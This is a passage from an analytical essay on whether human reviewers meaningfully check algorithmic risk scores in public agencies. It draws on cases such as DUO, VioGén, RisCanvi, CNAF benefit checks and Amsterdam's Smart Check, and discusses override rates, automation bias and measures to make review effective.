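DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used much simpler software. From 2012 to 2023, the agency checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents actually lived elsewhere. Its risk profile assigned points for age, type of education and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. Young students in vocational education who lived near their parents scored highest. Staff selected students from the resulting ranking by hand, and inspectors visited their homes.

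These reviewers had far more information than a number, because they could look at the student's file and then at the student's room. Yet Dutch journalists showed in 2023 that students with a migration background were heavily overrepresented among those DUO accused. More of these students attend vocational education and live close to their parents, so each selection could look reasonable by itself. The accounting firm PwC, which DUO had commissioned to investigate, confirmed the indirect discrimination in 2024. That November, the government announced that it would repay more than 10,000 students and set aside €61 million. DUO has stopped using the profile, which would probably not count as an AI system under the AI Act because it was a set of rules written by staff.

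### Police and prisons in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is at risk of more. An officer enters the woman's answers to a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, while at the highest she gets an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The officer, who has spoken to her, can raise the level by hand. However, a psychologist who has long been in charge of the system declined to disclose its exact formula.

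In a 2014 study that AlgorithmWatch cites, officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. The audit firm Eticas uses the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That is possible, but the officers may also have agreed with most of the ratings, especially since they had recorded the answers themselves. The figure is also 12 years old, so it does not describe the current software or the officers who use it.

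Eticas had no access to VioGén and relied on reverse engineering and interviews. Only 35 per cent of the women it interviewed knew their risk score, and 80 per cent reported problems with the system, but the sample was not representative. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reported that victims rarely knew the algorithm's role in their cases. It also reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness or allowed an outside audit.

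The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but it does not show how good the ratings were. Suppose the software rates 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as high risk, and that 55 women in the first group and 43 in the second are later killed. Women in the high-risk group are then about seven times as likely to be killed, although most of the deaths are in the low-risk group. The review does show that officers who accept low ratings without much thought give up a chance to protect some of the women who will be killed.

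Spain's government has since overhauled VioGén after scrutiny of its effectiveness (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025). The revised version has no "no risk" level, which prevents women from being wrongly given that rating without relying on an officer to notice the mistake.

RisCanvi, a system that all prisons in Catalonia use, estimates the risk that inmates will reoffend or become violent. Catalan authorities introduced it for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders and later extended it to the general prison population. By 2022 it affected about 7,713 people, according to an Eticas audit described by Euronews (2024). Staff interview each inmate, usually every six months, and enter information on 43 risk factors, including education, past violence and addiction. The system then rates the risk as low,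 medium or high.

Staff are free to disagree with the result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree in the great majority of cases, and the newspaper La Vanguardia put the disagreement rate at 3.2 per cent in 2021. These reviewers are much better placed than the Dutch officials were, because they know the inmate and supplied the facts behind the rating. In focus groups held for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals valued such tools for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases, but could not foresee a fully automated system.

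There is little evidence on whether psychologists should disagree with the ratings more often. Eticas points to a Catalan study of 410 prisoners who were temporarily released in 2010. Among those rated as having a high or medium risk of violent offending, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend. Their ratings were not necessarily all wrong, since many people with a medium risk will not reoffend. A psychologist who left such a rating unchanged may have judged the risk correctly even though the prisoner did not reoffend.

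More basically, staff often had no current rating to review. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment, either because nobody had carried one out or it was more than six months old. In March 2024 an inmate at Mas d'Enric prison killed a kitchen worker. The inmate had been suspended from the kitchen after a fight and allowed back in January. The protocol calls for a new assessment after a first act of aggression in prison, but the prison did not follow it, according to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member*. The Catalan government announced an update of the algorithm for 2025, which could improve the ratings but would not make staff carry out assessments on time.

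### Benefit checks in France

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, has published more about its reviewers than the other agencies. Every month its model scores all 13.8 million recipient households for the risk of an overpayment of at least €600 lasting six months or more. CNAF built the model, a logistic regression, from 12,000 randomly selected files that staff had checked. Of these, 18 per cent contained such an overpayment. CNAF does not update the model after each check, so it does not learn from its own selections, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

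Controllers in the local benefit offices get a list of files sorted by score, together with other information, and choose whom to check. They may depart from the order, for instance to plan an efficient route for home visits. In 2024 they carried out 166,000 checks based on the model, a third of them in person, and classed 7 per cent as fraud. The checks can be thorough. The agency's 700 sworn inspectors made 91,000 visits that year for all reasons, or about 130 each, which allows far more time per case than handling forty suspensions in a morning.

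The dispute is about the step before that. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee, gives two figures that seem to contradict each other. Under the previous model, 37 per cent of files with a score of 0.9 or higher went unchecked for 12 months, while controllers checked almost all of the files in the top 1 per cent. The group took the first figure as a sign that controllers did not decide automatically, but warned that a court could still treat the score as an automated decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

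The 37 per cent is weaker evidence of human judgement than it looks. One per cent of 13.8 million households is 138,000, and controllers made 166,000 checks. If they had worked down the list without using any judgement, they would have checked the top 1 per cent and about 28,000 more. Files lower on the list with scores above 0.9 would have gone unchecked for lack of time. CNAF also required an interval of 12 or 18 months between two model-based checks of the same household, which alone could rule out many high-scoring files. To show that controllers had used their judgement, CNAF would have to record why they passed over a file.

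The order of the list also affects who gets checked. Single-parent families make up about 16 per cent of households, judging by the working group's figures. They account for 27 per cent of the large, long-lasting overpayments, but 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent of scores under the previous model. The group expected them to make up around 40 to 43 per cent of checks if controllers checked five times as many files. A controller who follows the list conscientiously therefore checks single-parent families disproportionately often, and would have to look at the whole list to notice.

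The organisations challenging the model before the Conseil d'État argue that the score is itself the decision. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), they say it makes no difference that controllers reportedly see only the order of the files, not the scores, since the order has the same effect. This argument is persuasive for files at the top of the list. They add that if the score did not significantly affect who was checked, the processing would be unnecessary and so unlawful anyway. This second argument is incomplete, since being checked may not itself be a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR.

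CNAF replies that the score is not a decision and that the variables are needed to calculate benefits. Since January 2026 it has used a new model that leaves out sex, nationality, address and previous checks, and it trains controllers to recognise possible bias. The claimants object that the new model still discriminates. La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice so that the ruling would apply across Europe. A hearing was due in spring 2026, but no judgment appears to have been published by early December.

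### Fraud selection in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, used machine learning to score claims for temporary parental benefit, which parents receive when they stay home with a sick child. It sent the claims with the highest scores to its investigators. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and those without a university degree.

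The agency has not published how often its investigators cleared the people the model had selected. According to a presentation published by the insurer Afa Försäkring (2024), it completed about 30,500 control investigations in 2023 across all benefits and methods of selection, and about 53 per cent of them led to some action, such as a refusal, a reduction or a demand for repayment. The rest led to none, which suggests that investigators did not simply confirm every suspicion, but it is impossible to tell whether they were equally careful with cases from the model.

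The data protection authority IMY began examining the selection in June 2025. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Försäkringskassan stopped using the model. IMY closed the case with its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. Försäkringskassan has not given up the method, however, and its *Plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga FUT inom sjukpenning* (2026) describes a risk profile it has used for sickness benefit since October 2025.

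### Reviewers who noticed errors

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. Neither the workers nor their managers knew at first.

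In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it had been miscalculated, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history, so they could form their own view of the risk. The study does not measure whether they were right about the children, since a correctly calculated score can also be a poor prediction.

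Well-documented European examples are harder to find. The clearest is the screening of air passengers, where staff could compare each match with other information about the passenger and rejected at least five in six. This rejection rate shows that they were not simply approving the system's output, but it does not show how many wrong matches they accepted.

### What an override rate leaves open

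The published figures do not all measure the same thing.

| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-seeker profiles | 0.58% | Profiles that clerks changed |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | Results that prison staff disagreed with |
| VioGén | 5% | Ratings that officers did not keep |
| French benefit checks | 37% | Files scoring 0.9 or more that nobody checked within a year |
| Air passenger screening | At least 83% | Matches that staff rejected |

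How often reviewers reject a system's output depends partly on the system, so it doesn't by itself show how alert they are. Most matches in passenger screening are bound to be wrong because the cases it looks for are very rare. A trained officer who has just filled in a questionnaire may find the resulting rating reasonable nearly every time.

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong and on how reviewers treat its right and wrong recommendations:

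override rate = (share wrong × share of wrong ones rejected) + (share right × share of right ones rejected)

Suppose two municipalities each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 50, an override rate of 5 per cent. In the first, the model is wrong 50 times and officials find every mistake, so no wrong decisions remain. In the second, the model is wrong 400 times and officials reject one file in twenty regardless of merit. This corrects 20 mistakes and creates 30 new ones, leaving 410 wrong decisions.

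Telling these offices apart requires knowing how often the model is wrong. The most direct way to find out is to have experienced officials decide a random sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation, then compare their decisions with those of the model and the original reviewers. The sample must include files that the model did not flag. CNAF has an unusual advantage because its staff already check 6,000 randomly chosen files a year. It plans to compare its model's results with those of random selection and of choosing the households that receive the most money.

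Appeals are less useful on their own, because most people whose benefit stops never appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases or better advice. In Poland nobody could appeal against a profile, so there were no appeals to learn from. Even the outcome can mislead when the decision concerns a risk of violence. If police protect a woman because VioGén rated her at high risk and she comes to no harm, the rating may still have been right, because the protection may have worked.

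An easier check is to compare override rates over time. If officials override fewer recommendations when they are busy, although the model and the mix of cases are the same, they are probably overlooking mistakes. There is limited evidence of this from Spain. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, police officers raised the risk rating given by the VioGén software in 5 per cent of cases, and in fewer when they felt overworked. Because officers' workload does not affect the software's accuracy, this drop is better evidence of passive review than the 95 per cent agreement rate, although it comes from a small and unrepresentative study.

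Comparing officials can also help show whether they judge files on their merits. If one official rejects 15 per cent of similar files and another rejects none, at least one of them probably does not. CNAF intends to publish to its ethics committee the share of files left unchecked after several months, by score and by group. These figures will show whether controllers treat groups differently, but not whether they left files unchecked by choice or for lack of time, unless they also give their reasons.

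### Why officials go along with the software

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. Panoptykon named it as one reason Polish clerks changed so few profiles, and it fits what auditors heard about Spanish police. Workload can also affect the score before a reviewer sees it. In the new French model, the risk factor rises 2.9-fold for recipients whose repeated downward corrections to their pre-filled income average more than €150 a month, if a specialist unit has not yet verified them. A backlog in that unit can therefore move honest recipients to the top of another office's list.

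Targets make human review worse when an agency counts only one kind of success. According to Amnesty, the Dutch tax administration was expected to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. An official who cleared a family contributed nothing to that sum. The model used by CNAF, the French family benefits agency, is designed to detect only overpayments, because most uncorrected errors are of that kind. But a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024 was owed to recipients or otherwise adjusted in their favour. An agency that counts those corrections as results gives its staff a reason to look for both kinds of error.

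In many systems, officials have to explain why they disagree with the software but not why they agree. Even short explanations add up over a day of forty files, and no one notices when an official agrees without explaining why. This extra work does not always stop them from disagreeing. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania often overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. They could give a concrete reason, such as something the caller had said. Explaining a disagreement is harder for officials who have only a vague sense that a score is wrong.

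What reviewers knew explains the differences between the cases better than any other factor. The Dutch officials knew that an application had scored highly but not why. The hotline workers and the staff who screened air passengers had evidence that the software lacked or had handled badly. DUO's staff had plenty of information about each student but could not see the pattern across thousands of selections, so access to individual files is not enough. People outside the agency often lack information too. A woman who does not know that VioGén has rated her at low risk cannot tell the officer what the questionnaire missed. According to the AI Incident Database, if officers have no clear instructions on when to intervene, women may receive different scores depending on who takes their report.

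Fear of blame also affects whether officials change the software's ratings. Panoptykon found that Polish clerks worried about how their superiors would react if they changed a profile. Prison staff have more at stake, because they can be blamed if they sign off on a lower rating and the inmate kills someone, whereas if they keep a rating that is too high, the inmate stays in prison longer and nobody can prove that it was unnecessary. For police officers, raising a woman's risk level immediately creates more work for their colleagues, while accepting a low rating becomes a problem only if she is attacked, and then the officer can point to the software.

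## What would make human review effective?

Laws that require human review can do harm if reviewers cannot do what the laws expect of them. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Like the GDPR, 20 of them restrict solely automated decisions, while 14 emphasise officials' freedom to depart from the algorithm and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide any of these forms of oversight, and that requiring them lets agencies adopt algorithms that nobody would accept without a human involved.

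### Oversight as cover for a bad tool

London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in the United States regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

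Green also describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the police leadership and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to use this system. In the invented case, the municipality chose the model and the threshold of 70, but the official's name is on the suspension.

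Green argues that if an agency does not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). This test suits a model that recommends stopping people's rent money and is wrong 86 per cent of the time, but it is too strict for a tool that only selects files for a closer look, since staff may be expected to clear most of them.

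Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show through experiments that they can, first with lay people and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

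Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the research more favourably. They call the results mixed and cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors. They also describe a way of dividing the work between the system and a human. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a human chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions.

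Later evidence supports part of this reply. The 2024 meta-analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI on their own. Review may therefore work in some settings, but an agency cannot assume that it will. Green accepts that better design could bring some improvement, but adds that even perfect reviewers would help to legitimise systems that are unjust however accurate they are. That objection is strong against predictive policing, for example, if one thinks the practice itself is wrong. It is weaker against checking whether a benefit application is correct, which an agency may legitimately do.

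### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

1. causal power, meaning that they can change the system or its effects;
2. epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and their options;
3. self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and follow it through;
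4. fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

The first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an official who lacks one of them is an ineffective reviewer and hard to blame fairly.

The official in the invented case has about six minutes per file. That can be enough time to exercise causal power if one click lets the payments continue. But if the click sends the file to a supervisor who always restores the suspension, the official has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The official would also lose much of this power on a busy day if the software suspended payment whenever nobody had decided by the evening.

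Epistemic access is harder to achieve in six minutes. The official can compare the stated income with the tax record in that time, but may need to call the tenant's employer to find out why the two differ. Unless the official can set the file aside while payments continue, the suspension will often go out before the employer calls back.

By the thirty-fifth file, an official may lack the self-control to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose mind wanders during the dull job of overseeing driverless vehicles. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts their conditions but replaces self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency also requires that staff need not fear the consequences of an override. Both problems can occur in the same office. Breaks and more varied work help with tiredness, but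 officials who are afraid to override the system need a manager who accepts overrides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly links effective oversight to a stimulating task and autonomy at work.

Reviewers' intentions depend partly on what the agency rewards. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with benefit recipients' reported income between 2016 and 2019, and often issued debt notices on that basis. According to the EDPS, employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Officials who can only confirm what the software proposes may feel the same way about a suspension.

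The four conditions define effective oversight, but they do not specify how much time or knowledge is enough. They also concern only one person in one situation. Staff at DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, could have met all four for every student and still missed the discrimination, so somebody else has to examine the totals across students.

### Six measures and what they cost

Most measures to improve review take working time. The table gives rough estimates of that time for the municipality with 10,000 applications and 1,140 flags, assuming that these are annual totals and that a careful review takes 20 minutes.

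| Measure | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|
| Spend 20 minutes on each flag instead of six | 266 |
| Mix in one unflagged file for every flagged one | 380 |
| Plant 50 test files | 17, plus preparation |
| Audit a tenth of all reviewed flags | 38 |
| Have a second official check each planned suspension | 146 |

Review could be more effective if the official read the file and recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score. Green cites experiments in which such a step improved decisions made with an algorithm's help. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think for themselves first partly counters the influence of the system's answer, although people like the system less as a result. The municipality would also learn how often the score changed officials' minds. However, hiding the score does little if officials receive only flagged files, because they know that every application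 they see was flagged as suspect. Mixing in unflagged files solves this and may reveal some of the incorrect applications that the model missed, but it doubles the number of files.

The EDPS suggests testing people who oversee algorithms much as airports test security staff, who sometimes see a fictional weapon in an X-ray image and learn at once whether they missed it. A municipality could plant files that the model wrongly flags for a missing document and count how many of these errors officials notice. If they catch 30 of 50, the true detection rate is probably somewhere between 45 and 75 per cent. The municipality should plant justified flags too, or an official who rejects every flag will get a perfect score. The airport method is only indirect evidence for benefits offices, where mistakes are often less clear-cut than a gun in a bag. Planted files also test only for errors that someone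 has thought of, and the software must keep them from affecting real people.

**Audits of accepted and overridden cases.** Experienced staff decide a sample of files again without seeing the first result. In its checklist, the EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate and wants samples to include different outcomes. Checking only overrides can hide mistakes in the accepted cases. Suppose officials reject 5 per cent of 1,140 flags regardless of merit. An auditor who examines only those 57 overrides will find that 49 were correct and may conclude that the officials are excellent, even though 931 of the 1,083 flags they accepted were wrong. A tenth of the accepted files would contain about 93 of these mistakes. The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the harm and misses people outside the sample. To help them, the municipality would have to reopen similar cases when it finds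 a pattern of mistakes.

The EDPS recommends limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during review. This probably helps, because time pressure makes automation bias worse, but no experiment has established how many benefit files an official should review in a morning. The municipality could make time for this by raising the threshold above 70. Officials would then have fewer flags to review and fewer honest tenants would come under suspicion, but the model would miss more incorrect applications.

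**A second reviewer**

In the earlier example, an official accepts 90 per cent of justified flags and 30 per cent of unjustified ones. If the municipality suspended payment only when two such officials independently agreed, unjustified suspensions would fall from 294 to about 88, and justified ones from 144 to about 130. This calculation is optimistic, because two people who trust the same score will tend to make the same mistakes. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, and those who work in sequence. The cheaper version in the table is sequential, so the second official knows that a colleague wanted to suspend payment and may defer to that judgement.

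**External audit.** The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how far officials depend on the system, whether the screen and the available time allow proper review, and whether the agency welcomes disagreement. It also discusses legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to design institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail, for example by limiting their terms and having several people decide together. Outside auditors can notice problems that an agency has reason to overlook, but only if they can see its records. Audits also vary in price and quality. Amsterdam paid the consulting firm Deloitte €35,000 for work on a fraud model, and Deloitte approved of the project, which later failed.

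### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model had more safeguards than almost any comparable system. The city began designing it in 2019 to choose which social assistance applications its investigators should examine. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

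The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Its developers chose a type of model that people can interpret. The city consulted data protection bodies, Deloitte and a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but still wanted the project stopped. Its members considered it disproportionate to score every applicant when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

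The city first tried the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city's caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly select women and Dutch nationals. Developers almost eliminated the model's gap between nationalities by changing how much weight different cases had in the training data.

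This made the model fair by the city's chosen measure, the share of each group that it wrongly flagged. Other measures can give different results. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups, and also correctly flags 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second. The model treats the groups equally by the city's measure, but its flags are wrong half the time in the first group and two-thirds of the time in the second. Correcting for nationality also widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

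In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers' process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, so the bias had reversed. Some of this may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the women, a gap about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

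Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the new bias was harder to explain. The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not make the comparison it most needed, between the model and caseworkers on the same applications.

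The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. The official later explained that such a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on top of the Deloitte contract. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured their bias and not systematically corrected it.

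Smart Check supports Green's view that an institution has to test the whole arrangement and be willing to abandon it. Investigators who examined one flagged application at a time could not have seen that the model treated women differently. But the case also shows a limit of approval in advance, since the corrected model passed its test and then failed on live applications. Democratic oversight was weak too, since the city council learned about the project in the month the pilot was due to start and had no vote on it.

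### Alternatives to reviewing every case

An agency could restrict itself to fixed rules or interpretable models. The EDPS sees clear advantages in them for decisions that officials cannot easily assess on their own, and Finland already requires fixed rules for fully automated decisions. Even with an interpretable model like Smart Check, or a simpler tool like DUO's points table, someone still has to compare the results for different groups, although interpretability makes it easier to find out why the results differ.

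An agency could also automate the first decision and have a human decide afresh whenever someone objects. Officials would then spend their time on people who dispute the outcome and may have new facts. But Green argues that people have to act after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. If the municipality suspended payment on every flag and one in ten of the wrongly suspended tenants objected, officials could correct at most 98 of the 980 mistakes. The arrangement is much safer if payments continue until the objection is decided, and safer still if the automated decision only imposes a small fee.

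Agencies can also do without a model. In Green's scheme, humans should decide alone if a decision requires much individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. The human process can still be unfair, as Amsterdam's figures show. An agency could avoid both human and model bias by choosing files at random, but it would find fewer errors. About 23 of 1,140 randomly chosen applications would contain incorrect information, compared with 160 among those the model flagged. Whether finding 137 more errors justifies using a model depends on what happens to the honest people it selects, since a brief request for a payslip is easier to justify than a home visit.

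### When automation can be fairer

Passive review can be worse for people than an openly automated decision. An official who signs almost everything adds delay but little protection. The signature also lets the municipality claim that a human made the decision, and the tenant may then lose the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions.

A program also applies the same criteria to every file, so developers can measure its errors and correct them for everyone at once. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias Amsterdam made no systematic attempt to correct. Green would also leave decisions that require little discretion mainly to an algorithm, provided it has proved trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

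This is a good argument for automatically renewing a benefit when reliable records show that the tenant meets fixed conditions. It does not justify letting the housing-benefit model suspend benefits automatically, because most of that model's flags are wrong. Automated systems treat similar applicants consistently, which makes errors easier to correct but also means an undetected error affects all of those applicants.

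The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the agency uses the model for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have not applied. Someone wrongly identified by such a model might receive an unnecessary letter but would not lose their rent money.
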